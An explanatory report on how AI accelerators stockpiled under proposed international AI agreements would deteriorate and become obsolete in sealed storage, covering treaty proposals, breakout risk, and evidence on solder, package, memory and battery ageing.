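# How AI accelerators age and become obsolete in long-term storage

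## Why an AI agreement might put chips in storage

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known is Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Computing capacity is now measured in H100-equivalents, so a data centre with the capacity of ten H100s counts as ten H100-equivalents. Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would halt or slow the most advanced AI development, largely by controlling accelerators. Governments that signed one could have many more chips than they need for the permitted work. They could destroy the surplus, or switch it off, seal it and keep it. Because hardware deteriorates in storage and newer chips overtake it, a stockpile might be much less useful after ten years than when inspectors sealed it. Whether keeping it would then be about as safe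 as destroying it depends on how accelerators age and on what a party that broke the seals could still do with them.

### What an accelerator needs around it

An H100 has a large logic die that does the arithmetic. Stacks of thin memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside it in the same package and supply it with data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Solder connects the package to a board that also holds the components regulating its voltage. A common type of server combines eight of these boards with one or two ordinary processors, conventional memory, storage drives, power supplies and a cooling system, which uses either fans or liquid running across metal plates. These servers use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about a kilowatt per chip.

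For training, the network links matter almost as much as the chips. Developers train large models by splitting the work across thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could limit training by requiring small groups of chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A large training run would then take so long that it would hardly be worth attempting. Similarly, a party that kept a stockpile of accelerators but lost the switches and cables would have to replace those parts before it could train anything large.

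### From limits on AI to limits on chips

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, regard computing hardware as the main point of intervention for a halt. Better algorithms also advance AI, but a person can memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere, while ten thousand accelerators need a building, a substation and a cooling plant. Accelerators are also hard to replace because few companies can make them. TSMC produces about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and only ASML builds the lithography machines for the finest circuits.

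Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown holders. Any plan to store or destroy chips therefore starts from an inventory that doesn't identify every owner.

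The most detailed plan so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., draft of November 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations) in total and requiring approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

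These limits on computation imply limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. They therefore set the largest unsupervised cluster at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to locate and list every larger cluster and consolidate them into facilities declared to inspectors. Big data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

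Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft includes this consolidation. It does so because present-day chips lack the security features that would let an inspector trust a remote report of what they are doing. The notes to a related version of the treaty, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe centralisation as the only feasible option at present, short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles. They add that gathering the chips would make it easier to destroy them later if a party persisted in violating the treaty.

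### Destruction, sealed storage or monitored use

MIRI wants most chips to keep working. Under its draft agreement, accelerators in declared facilities could run existing AI models, with inspections, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared workloads to confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Chips that keep running on these terms are permitted-use chips. Storage is the fallback. If the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance about what the hardware is doing, its owner must power it off, and inspectors or approved instruments must continually verify that it stays off. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It contains the same clause. Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on this fallback because complete shutdown still works when every subtler method leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from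 a single point.

The clause sets no time limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that chips might stay off until monitoring technology matures, and they adopt a 2024 estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress. The halt could last for decades. A chip switched off under the clause might therefore return to use after a couple of years, or it might become part of a sealed stockpile, a store of accelerators kept switched off under seals and inspection, with no permitted use. The draft does not plan for warehouses full of idle chips, but its fallback would produce them if verification stayed poor.

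Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposes that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He concedes that a well-executed comprehensive deal would probably be better, since the surviving chips could do safety research or ordinary economic work. But destruction would be easy to verify, whereas inspectors would struggle to confirm that millions of running chips were not advancing AI capabilities. The scheme requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate this to within 5%, which he considers good enough for a minimal version.

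Critics have questioned both the accuracy of chip counts and the waste of destroying chips. One respondent pointed out that two public estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50%, and that counting errors matter more as the cuts deepen. If the parties agree to destroy 90% of their chips and one of them hides 5% of its stock, that party keeps nearly 15% of its original stock instead of the intended 10%. This is a sound objection to deep cuts, but it doesn't favor storage over destruction, because a party can hide chips as easily under either.

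The complaint that destroying chips is wasteful starts from a comparison with nuclear disarmament. Warheads beyond what deterrence requires contribute almost nothing to an economy, while even very old chips can do useful civilian work. This argument favours permitted use more than sealed storage, since a chip in a sealed room does no civilian work either. But storage keeps the option of using the chip later, which destruction permanently removes. Barnett and colleagues count reversibility among the things that the designers of a halt must consider once safety is assured.

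A more recent proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would leave nearly all the hardware intact. In this scenario, offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, describes the arrangement as a stalemate in which either country can destroy the other's computing hardware if it accepts the loss of its own. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing capacity, although many of the essential verification systems do not yet exist. Until those systems exist, governments that want to keep their chips and reassure each other may have to leave many of the chips switched off.

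The danger in keeping stored chips is breakout, in which a party abandons the agreement, openly or in secret, and pursues the AI development it forbids. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the party has completed a stated amount of forbidden computation. MIRI uses a broader measure, the time until a group succeeds in building a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much computation that would take, whereas the time to complete a stated number of FLOP can be calculated. The stockpile also has a hedge value for its holder, as insurance against the agreement's collapse. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to keep its own chips and to want its rival's chips gone. Ageing reduces both the breakout threat and the hedge value.

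### Three forms of storage

The power-off clause in MIRI's draft agreement applies to "AI hardware", which the draft defines as the chips together with networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. The simplest way to comply is to leave the servers in their racks, disconnect the power and seal the switchgear and doors. This avoids damage in transit, and the machines could be running again soon after someone restored power and cooling. Because they could restart so quickly, inspectors would have to watch the hall continuously. The fans, drives and coolant loops would also age along with the chips, in whatever air the building provides without the machines' heat.

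Removing the accelerator boards gives the parties more control over storage conditions. Technicians could seal each board in an antistatic, moisture-barrier bag with a drying agent and keep the bags in a cool room, perhaps in a different country from the servers. Inspectors could then count serial numbers instead of monitoring a data centre. However, each removal and reinstallation could bend a connector or destroy a circuit with static electricity. The boards are also useless until somebody finds or builds compatible servers, though that delay helps an agreement meant to slow breakout.

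The stockpile could also consist of logic dies, HBM stacks or finished packages that have not yet been soldered to a board. Such stocks might arise if an agreement stopped production partway along the supply chain. They are small and easy to seal, but the holder could not use them without an assembly line and, for bare dies, an advanced packaging plant. The electronics industry has long stored loose components, and much of what engineers know about ageing in storage comes from them. That knowledge applies less well to a complete server, which contains many more kinds of part and has usually run hot for years before going into storage.

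### The claim that ageing makes storage safe

There is an intuitive argument that none of this needs much worry, because time will disarm the stockpile. Scher and colleagues supply the intuition in a remark that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Stored chips fail at a meaningful rate, so that after some years the survival fraction, the share that work when switched on again, is well below one.
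2. Newer generations of chips reduce the survivors to a small share of the computing capacity available.
3. Breakout depends on that share, and not on the absolute quantity of computing in the stockpile.
4. Keeping the chips therefore adds little to breakout compared with destroying them.

The remark gives the argument less support than it seems to. It comes from a comparison of selling chips, which gives the buying country capacity for a few years, with selling the equipment to make them, which gives it capacity for much longer. It concerns chips in use, and it does not distinguish those that break from those replaced by faster ones. A sealed chip does not wear from operation, and no owner is deciding whether to replace it for commercial reasons. There appear to be no published tests of accelerators after years in storage, so the first premise has to rest on evidence from other components.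 MIRI's draft also makes no allowance for age, since it treats even broken and surplus chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction.

The second premise holds only if chips keep improving. Yet the same draft prohibits research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips and allows caps on their production. If those rules were followed, a chip stored in the agreement's first year would fall behind new chips much more slowly than one stored today, and perhaps hardly at all.

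The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If it is true, rapid progress elsewhere could make a stockpile negligible even when every chip in it still works. If it is false, only physical failure reduces the threat, and the argument rests on the first premise alone. The third premise has some merit where breakout is a race, because a party with a small fraction of the world's computing would have trouble outrunning rivals who responded with all of theirs. Scher and colleagues take the opposite view when they explain why tracking only newly made chips would not be enough, writing that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". Breaking the seals would turn monitored chips into unmonitored ones. On their assumptions about speed, 1,600 H100s could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days, however fast the newest chips had become. Better algorithms would make old hardware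 more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, a trend that their proposed research restrictions are meant to interrupt.

The comparison in the fourth premise depends on what else the parties dismantle. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if both the existing chips and their supply chain were gone. Destroying the chips while the factories kept running would cause a shorter delay, and new production might then be a quicker route to breakout than a stockpile.

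## Shelf ageing and wear in silicon, packages and solder joints

The argument that a stockpile will stop being a threat over time starts from hardware failure, but most of what engineers know about chip failures concerns chips in use. Operation causes wear through current, voltage, heat, and repeated heating and cooling. Shelf ageing is the physical change in unpowered hardware. Switching an accelerator off stops nearly all wear at once, but shelf ageing continues, and moisture may harm a cold chip more than a hot one.

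### Damage that needs power

An H100 can draw 700 watts at less than one volt, so hundreds of amperes flow through its wiring. Electrons moving through a narrow metal wire push some of the atoms along with them, an effect called electromigration. Gaps open where atoms leave and can eventually break the wire, while atoms that pile up can touch the next wire and cause a short circuit. Electromigration also damages the solder bumps under the die.

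Transistors age because of voltage. Each one switches when a voltage acts across an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. Over years of use, charge becomes trapped in that layer and changes the voltage at which the transistor switches, which slows the circuit. In the worst case, the insulator breaks down and current leaks through it. Some of the trapped charge escapes once the voltage is removed, so an unpowered chip may recover slightly.

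Heating and cooling strain the solder joints because the materials in a package expand by different amounts. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and the organic board beneath it by about 15. At a point 25 millimetres from the centre of the package, a rise of 50 degrees shifts the two by 15 micrometres relative to each other, which deforms the solder between them. Manufacturers fill the gap around the bumps with an epoxy called underfill, which spreads the strain, but thousands of cycles can still start cracks and lengthen them. A warehouse at a steady temperature avoids these cycles, while in an unheated one that swings by ten degrees between day and night, each cycle causes about a fifth of the 15-micrometre shift.

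Apart from the slight recovery in the transistors, this damage is permanent. An accelerator that has trained models for three years goes into storage with any cracks and voids it already has.

### Damage that continues in storage

Corrosion needs moisture and usually some contamination, such as chloride left on a board by handling or dust. Where two different metals touch under a film of moisture, they form a tiny battery and one of them dissolves, even without an outside voltage. Power adds another form of corrosion by driving metal ions from one conductor towards another, so a damp board corrodes in fewer ways when it is switched off.

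The plastics and epoxies in a package also absorb water from the air. Ravimanalan's (2021) University of Maryland thesis, *Assessment of Packaging Media Used in Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components*, explains that this weakens the bond between the die and the plastic moulded around it. The layers can then separate, which is called delamination. If a factory solders a damp package to a board, the heat turns the water to vapour, which can crack the plastic. Baking the package first drives the water out. Cracking is a much greater risk for stocks of loose packages than for finished accelerator boards, which have already been soldered.

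Solder joints change even in a cool, dry room. The usual lead-free solder, mostly tin with a little silver and copper, melts at about 217°C. Measured from absolute zero, 25°C is 61% of that temperature, warm enough for atoms to migrate slowly. Copper from the contact pads moves into the tin and forms layers of copper-tin compounds called intermetallics. A thin layer holds the joint together. According to *How Long Term Storage Causes Aging in Electronic Components*, on the trade site Passive Components, layers that keep growing can turn brittle, raise the electrical resistance and weaken the joint. Their thickness usually increases roughly with the square root of time, so a layer takes four times as long to reach twice the thickness.

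Tin surfaces can also grow whiskers, thin crystals that conduct electricity and can short neighbouring contacts. Rochester Electronics, which sells discontinued chips from long-term stock, reports lengths of up to 10 millimetres in *The Effects of Long-Term Storage on Solderability of Semiconductor Components*. Citing NASA, it says there is no generally accepted explanation for the growth, which may begin anywhere from seconds to years after manufacture. If some parts start to grow whiskers only after several years, longer storage gives more of them time to start, so Rochester's conclusion that whiskers have no direct link with a component's age does not follow.

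### How temperature changes the rate

For damage that depends on heat, engineers estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius formula:

AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

AF is the acceleration factor, the number of times faster a process runs at the higher temperature T₂ than at the lower temperature T₁. Both temperatures are in kelvin, and the constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea, the activation energy, is the energy barrier that atoms have to cross for the process to advance. A common assumption for failures in silicon chips is 0.7 eV. With that value, the exponent for a shelf at 25°C (298 K) and a chip running at 75°C (348 K) is 3.91 and the factor is about 50, so ten years on the shelf would do as much of this kind of damage as 73 days at 75°C. Cooling the store to 15°C would slow the process by a further factor of 2.6.

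The result is very sensitive to the activation energy, which differs between types of damage. Manufacturers often test packages by baking them for about 1,000 hours at 150°C. The last column below gives the equivalent number of years at 25°C.

| Activation energy | Slowing from 75°C to 25°C | 1,000 hours at 150°C, in years at 25°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 5 times | 4 |
| 0.5 eV | 16 times | 36 |
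| 0.7 eV | 50 times | 360 |
| 1.0 eV | 270 times | 11,000 |

Passing the bake therefore shows that a package can withstand a few years of storage or many thousands, depending on the mechanism. The formula also holds only if the same mechanism dominates at both temperatures.

Intermetallics grow more slowly in a stored accelerator than in a running one. If the activation energy is about 0.7 eV, three years of operation at 75°C causes as much growth in the joints as 150 years at 25°C. Ten years in storage would therefore add the same small amount to the layers in a used accelerator as in a new one, though the new one would start with thinner layers.

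The formula does not cover moisture, because temperature is its only variable. Corrosion also depends on humidity, contamination and the state of any sealed bag, and these can get worse when the power goes off. When a chip heats air from 25°C to 75°C, the air's relative humidity falls from 60% to about 5%, so an accelerator stays dry while running. Once it cools, the relative humidity at its surface rises twelvefold. One widely used model multiplies the Arrhenius factor by relative humidity raised to a power, often close to three. On that model, the extra humidity would outweigh the fifty-fold benefit of cooling. However, 5% humidity is well below the range engineers normally test, and the model comes from tests on parts under voltage.

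The formula also fails for whiskers, but for a different reason, which is that they seem to relieve mechanical stress in the tin. Heat helps atoms move, but it also lets the tin relax without growing a whisker. A hotter oven therefore does not reliably produce more whiskers, and a short oven test cannot replace ten years of storage.

### Tests on components from the warehouse

The longest series of storage studies comes from the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Madsen (2008), in *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, examined twenty of its products after 2 to 17 years in warehouses that stayed below 40°C and 90% relative humidity. The chips were small, with 3 to 48 contacts, and most of the work concerned leads finished in nickel, palladium and gold. Engineers looked for corrosion with optical and electron microscopes, opened packages to inspect the dies, and put samples through moisture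 and soldering tests. They found no sign of deterioration, and Madsen set the shelf life at more than 15 years. Only one of the twenty products, a three-pin device packed in 1991, was more than ten years old, so the figure relies heavily on the company's earlier tests.

Madsen left out solder bumps, which matter more for accelerators. *BGA Package Component Reliability After Long-Term Storage* (Key, Lange and Madsen, 2009) covers eleven products in ball-grid packages, which connect to a board through rows of solder balls on the underside. The samples had been stored for two to ten years, and the engineers aged some of them further with eight hours of steam before soldering them to boards and ceramic plates. The team also cut through solder balls and examined them with an electron microscope. The intermetallic layers inside looked normal, and the joints formed as well as those of new parts.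 Key and colleagues put the shelf life at more than ten years, about the age of their oldest samples.

The company repeated the work in 2020 on older stock. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues tested 56 production lots that had spent 10 to 21 years below 30°C and 80% relative humidity. Nine of the lots came from the 2008 risk assessment and had stayed in a Singapore warehouse ever since. The engineers baked the parts for four hours, soldered five to ten from each lot and inspected the joints. None of the 483 parts failed. Parts from one lot were made and stored together, so it is safer to count lots than parts. No failures in 56 lots shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 5% of such lots are bad. Treating every part as an independent trial would put the failure rate for parts below about 0.6%. For electrical performance,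 Smith and colleagues rely mainly on tests that run new chips hot and under voltage, which they regard as harsher than storage. Texas Instruments decided afterwards to drop its limits on storage time.

In Rochester Electronics' first trial, an outside assembly company soldered parts aged 3 to 16 years, from 57 date codes, to twenty boards. X-ray and optical inspection found no defects. A second study covered parts up to 17 years old. Rochester's product listing, *Long Term Storage Solutions*, describes the sample as eight products from five suppliers, with three kinds of lead finish. According to *Testing Confirms that Component Reliability Remains With Proper Long-Term Storage*, from the distributor DigiKey, staff X-rayed the parts, opened them with acid and lasers, cut through them, and checked their electrical function and timing against the data sheets. All of them still worked. The second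 study is better evidence for a sealed stockpile than a soldering test, because it tested whether old circuits still run at the right speed.

Rochester's third study, *Why Date Code Restrictions Are Obsolete*, reports less consistent results for parts aged 8 to 22 years, with up to 240 contacts. In a standard test that dips leads into molten solder, 29% of the lots showed a defect. In a second standard test, which imitates assembly on a board, 28% did. The two tests often failed different lots, and failures did not correlate with age. When four assembly sites soldered the parts to real boards, inspection found no defects. Its author, Deisz, a Rochester vice president, concludes that the standard tests are too strict. He may well be right, since soldering to a real board is closer to actual use than a dip in solder. But Rochester's business is old chips, and Texas Instruments also gains if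 customers accept old stock, so neither firm is a disinterested judge of how long components last.

Arnold, Tulkoff and Caswell of DfR Solutions, a reliability consultancy, report less favourable results in *Solderability after Long-Term Storage*. They tested three reels of tin-plated components that had been in storage for up to five years. They aged samples further in steam at about 93°C, counting each day as a year on the shelf. By the Arrhenius formula, that equivalence implies an activation energy of about 0.8 eV. They then used a sensitive balance to measure how strongly molten solder pulled on the leads. Parts made in 2003 took solder poorly even before the steam. The same product made in 2000 did better at first, but it also took solder poorly after half a day of steam. Chips of a different type, in a small plastic package, declined more slowly but still failed to meet some industry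 limits after the equivalent of one more year in storage.

The test covered only three parts per reel at each step, too few to estimate a failure rate. But it showed that two batches of the same product can age very differently, and Arnold and colleagues advise checking every batch before storage. A stronger flux, the chemical that cleans metal during soldering, fixed one of the bad parts, which suggested that surface oxide was the cause. Flux can remove oxide, but nothing can reverse the growth of intermetallics, so Arnold and colleagues consider temperature the most important thing to control in storage.

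### Sealed bags and storage standards

Component makers keep moisture out with barrier bags, which contain a drying agent and a card that changes colour in damp air. Water still gets through the bag, at a rate that depends on the film's area, its thickness and the difference in humidity between the two sides. The drying agent takes up this water but becomes less effective as it fills, so the humidity in the bag slowly rises.

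Ravimanalan measured how quickly moisture enters sealed bags by putting wireless sensors inside them with different amounts of drying agent and leaving them in hot, humid chambers. From the experiment, he estimated that a bag with 16.5 grams of clay as the drying agent, stored at 40°C and 93% relative humidity, would reach 5% humidity inside after six years and 10%, the limit in an industry standard, after eleven. A calculation from physical principles gave seven years to reach 5%, or 22 years in a milder store at 25°C and 60% humidity. These estimates all assume that neither the bag nor the clay deteriorates. At 5% humidity, a stored accelerator would be about as dry as one running at 75°C in ordinary room air.

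Other bags may perform much worse. Madsen estimated that a standard bag lasts 32 months and a special storage bag more than five years, and recommended repacking with fresh materials. The bags in the thesis were about the size of a paperback. A bag for an accelerator board would need more surface area and so would let in more water. A holder could compensate by using more drying agent or repacking regularly, but each repacking would mean breaking a seal in front of inspectors.

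The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62435 series, *Electronic components*, is one of several standards for long-term storage. Part 2 (2017) covers deterioration: oxidised leads, cracking during soldering, delamination, corrosion, electrical changes, radiation damage, and risks to solder bumps and programmable memory. Part 6 (2018) covers packaged devices and includes renewing the dry packing and reassessing the inventory. According to Ravimanalan, the series recommends storage at 5 to 40°C and 20 to 50% relative humidity.

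*Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices* (GEIA-STD-0003A, 2017), a standard from the American engineering body SAE International, is stricter. Ravimanalan gives its limits as 17 to 25°C and 7 to 25% humidity, and describes its four levels of packing, which range from a sealed bag with drying agent to a bag inside a container of dry nitrogen for irreplaceable parts. SAE International explicitly excludes failure mechanisms that are built into a device and would progress however it was stored, and it names tin whiskers, diffusion in the plating and intermetallics. A stockpile could follow every rule in the standard and still lose chips to those causes. Ravimanalan criticises both of these standards, and a third, JEP 160, for not specifying when the packing needs replacing. JEP 160 does recommend storing spare samples beside the valuable parts, so that staff can cut some of them up at intervals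 and look for damage.

### From small components to accelerators

Much of this research is about whether old parts can still be soldered. That matters for stockpiles of loose packages and for the spare parts technicians would need to repair boards, but hardly for an accelerator already on a board, because its existing joints only have to hold. The inspections of old dies, the cross-sections of solder balls and Rochester's electrical tests apply better to mounted accelerators.

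Those results come from much simpler parts than an accelerator package. The largest part in the 2020 study by Smith and colleagues had 104 contacts, and the largest in Rochester's third study had 240. An accelerator package has thousands of solder balls underneath and many more tiny bumps inside, which connect the logic die and the stacked memory to the layer that carries signals between them. The number of joints alone raises the risk of failure. If each joint had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in storage, and any failure disabled the part, a chip with 100 joints would almost certainly survive, but a package with 100,000 would fail about one time in ten. Many of the bumps deliver power in parallel, so losing one may do no harm. Even so, a soldering test on a few hundred small chips could not detect a one-in-a-million risk per joint.

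Small bumps also contain less solder. If intermetallic layers 3 micrometres thick form at each end of a joint, they use up 1.5% of a solder ball 400 micrometres tall, but 40% of a bump with only 15 micrometres of solder. Such a joint can still carry current, but it may crack more easily if somebody drops the board or heats it quickly. Most of this growth would have happened during assembly and years of hot running. The underfill may be a bigger worry in storage, since it is an epoxy and absorbs water. Where it separates from the die, the nearby bumps bear the strain without its support the next time the chip heats up.

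The closest evidence in these studies is on flip-chip packages, in which the die sits face down on solder bumps, as it does in an accelerator. In *Flip-chip BGA reliability* (2018), Texas Instruments reports that these packages very rarely fail the high-temperature storage test. The test checks for diffusion damage, including voids, so the result is reassuring about the bumps. It provides less evidence about moisture, because a hot oven is dry. The company's experience with its own products also does not cover packages with several dies and stacked memory.

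The samples also differ in their history from many surplus accelerators. Texas Instruments and Rochester tested parts that had gone from the factory to the shelf, most of them in their original packing. A surplus accelerator would often come out of a data centre with several years of wear and dust on its board. If a joint had started to crack or a layer had begun to peel, moisture could get in through gaps that a new part doesn't have. The component studies therefore apply better to new accelerators than to used ones.

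### Failure records of running clusters

Failure records from data centres cover AI accelerators in use rather than in storage. The best-known example is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models. A training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and another 72 to the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 faults occurred over about 2,420 chip-years of operation, a rate of roughly 9% per chip per year. Memory accounts for 3 of those 9 percentage points.

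The rate counts all interruptions, though some interrupted chips return to work after a restart or a repair. It also describes a young cluster under an exceptionally heavy load, where weak parts tend to fail early. Later data show how much the pattern depends on the hardware. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) covers 1,056 accelerators in a university supercomputer over 11.7 million hours of operation. H100s had memory errors about three times as often as the older A100s, but their other critical components were more robust.

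The 9% annual fault rate in Meta's cluster is not a reliable guide to how many chips a sealed stockpile would lose over ten years. Those faults arose while the chips were under current, voltage and heat, and nobody knows how many would have occurred without power. Storage also brings risks that a running chip avoids by staying hot and dry. A cluster's operators notice a fault within minutes, but the owner of a sealed stockpile can find out what fraction of the chips still work only by switching them on.

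The same record is a reason not to rely too heavily on the component studies, because the parts that held up so well over twenty years in a warehouse were extremely reliable to begin with. Smith and colleagues state that the company's analogue chips have fewer than ten failures per billion hours of operation. Meta's figure, which counts every interruption, is about 10,000 per billion hours.

### Military records of dormant electronics

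Missiles spend most of their lives switched off and then have to work at the first attempt, so the American armed forces studied dormant electronics decades ago. *Storage Reliability of Missile Materiel Program*, a US Army report, combines records of real storage with accelerated tests to predict the failure rates of simple integrated circuits without power. *Dormancy and Power On-Off Cycling Effects on Electronic Equipment and Part Reliability*, by Bauer, Cottrell and Gagnier, derives separate failure rates for dormant parts and for the effect of switching equipment on and off. The US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center (RADC) followed with *Impact of Non-Operating Periods on Equipment Reliability* (1985), which gives failure-rate models for non-operating parts in every environment except a satellite.

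A later engineering handbook, *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, gives failure-rate multipliers for microelectronics of 0.1 for dormant parts and 0.5 for parts working in an air-conditioned room. Dormancy thus cuts the failure rate by a factor of five, much less than the factor of fifty in the Arrhenius example. Dividing Meta's 9% by five would leave about 83% of the accelerators working after ten years, and dividing it by fifty would leave 98%. Both figures are unreliable as forecasts because they start from a failure rate for running chips. The Army's model is also based on circuits with at most a few hundred logic gates, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

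The parties to an agreement could better estimate how many accelerators fail in storage by following JEP 160's advice on spare samples. They could set aside 300 accelerators from several production batches, with different histories of use, and store them in the same conditions as the rest. If inspectors switched them on after five years and they all worked, then probably fewer than 1% of the accelerators in comparable stock would have failed.

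## Memory, batteries, capacitors and cooling parts in storage

An accelerator can come out of storage undamaged but be unusable because its server won't start. *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014), from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association ZVEI, advises anyone storing finished equipment to identify the component that ages first, because it limits how long the equipment can be stored. In an AI server, that component is probably a battery or a power-supply capacitor, either of which a technician can replace. The memory beside the processor should last much longer but is nearly impossible to replace.

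### High-bandwidth memory

HBM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away so quickly that the memory has to refresh every bit many times a second, and it loses all its data soon after the power goes off. An accelerator's HBM is therefore already blank when inspectors seal it. (The flash memory that holds the firmware has to keep its contents without power.) After storage, the HBM's cells must still be able to hold a charge between refreshes, and signals must still be able to pass up and down the stack.

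An H100 has five working memory stacks, each with eight memory dies on top of a base die. Signals travel through metal-filled holes in the dies and across solder microbumps between them. In *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (2023), Lee, Park and colleagues at the memory maker SK hynix tested stacks of this kind that had gaps of only 15 micrometres between dies. They mounted the stacks on a silicon layer and an organic base, much as in an accelerator. Without power, the packages passed a 1,008-hour test at 150°C and a 96-hour test at 130°C and 85% relative humidity.

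The component studies mostly used dry ovens, so the damp test adds evidence about humidity. Under the earlier humidity model, with a humidity exponent of three and an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the 96 hours correspond to about 65 years at 25°C and 50% humidity. At 0.5 eV they correspond to only nine years, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for a ten-year stockpile. Lee and colleagues also give no sample size, so the result sets no upper limit on the failure rate. They tested new packages, whereas many surplus accelerators have already been used.

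Evidence on how memory cells age comes from chips in use. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) reports tests on four HBM2 chips (an older generation of high-bandwidth memory) that stayed powered on for seven months. The tests measured how easily repeated access to one row of cells corrupted the rows next to it. Over that period, about 51% of the rows became more vulnerable to this corruption and nearly all the others became less vulnerable. The tests cannot show how much the cells would have changed with the power off.

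Failure rates from running machines are not much help either. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction, compares 5,600 failures per billion device-hours for HBM2 (about 5% a year) with 90 in another report (about 0.08% a year), and cautions that the underlying studies measured different things. Because these rates differ sixty-fold, adjusting them for dormancy will not produce a reliable storage rate.

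An accelerator can keep working despite small faults. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, every bank of memory has spare rows, which the hardware permanently substitutes for failing rows. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when a customer can return a faulty accelerator, this repair has failed if a bank with eight replaced rows needs a ninth, or if the accelerator has already used 512 replacements in total. On some chips of the H100's generation, NVIDIA can also shut off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, after which the chip works normally. NVIDIA's advisory on this repair warns that older driver software then rejects the chip's identity check. An inspector relying on that check could mistake a legitimate repair for tampering.

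The connections between the memory and the processor also have some redundancy. According to the chip-design company Synopsys, the HBM standard allows a manufacturer to test and repair failed connections after assembly. SK hynix lists repair of both cells and microbumps among the features available at that stage. A stack could therefore survive some damage from storage, as long as the damage was not concentrated in one place.

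Once the spares run out, the owner usually loses the whole accelerator. A note in AMD's Linux software, quoted in Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory*, describes HBM as "not individually replaceable like DIMMs", the plug-in modules of conventional memory. Solder and underfill hold each stack in place beside the logic die, and heating the package enough to remove one would risk damaging the others. Even in the factory, an unrecoverable defect in a single die ruins the stack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Updates Policy, Requires Full Testing of HBM Stacks* (2025) reports that a faulty stack could also ruin the package around it.

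The operators of the university supercomputer in *Story of Two GPUs* replace accelerators that repeatedly fail to remap bad memory rows. A holder with no replacements might try to salvage them. An H100 with a dead memory stack might run with 64 gigabytes instead of 80 if the stack could be disabled completely, but that would require the manufacturer's help and probably software changes.

### Batteries

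The smallest battery in a server is a lithium coin cell. Oracle's *Replaceable Components* explains that it powers the clock and the memory that holds the start-up settings. Lenovo's *Common components* specifies a CR2032 cell for a server with eight H100s. These cells lose little charge in storage. Energizer puts self-discharge at about 1% a year, and Duracell's *CR 2032 Lithium/Manganese Dioxide Battery* (2022) gives less than 1% after a year at 20°C. ZVEI's guideline shelf life for lithium cells of this general kind is 8 to 15 years.

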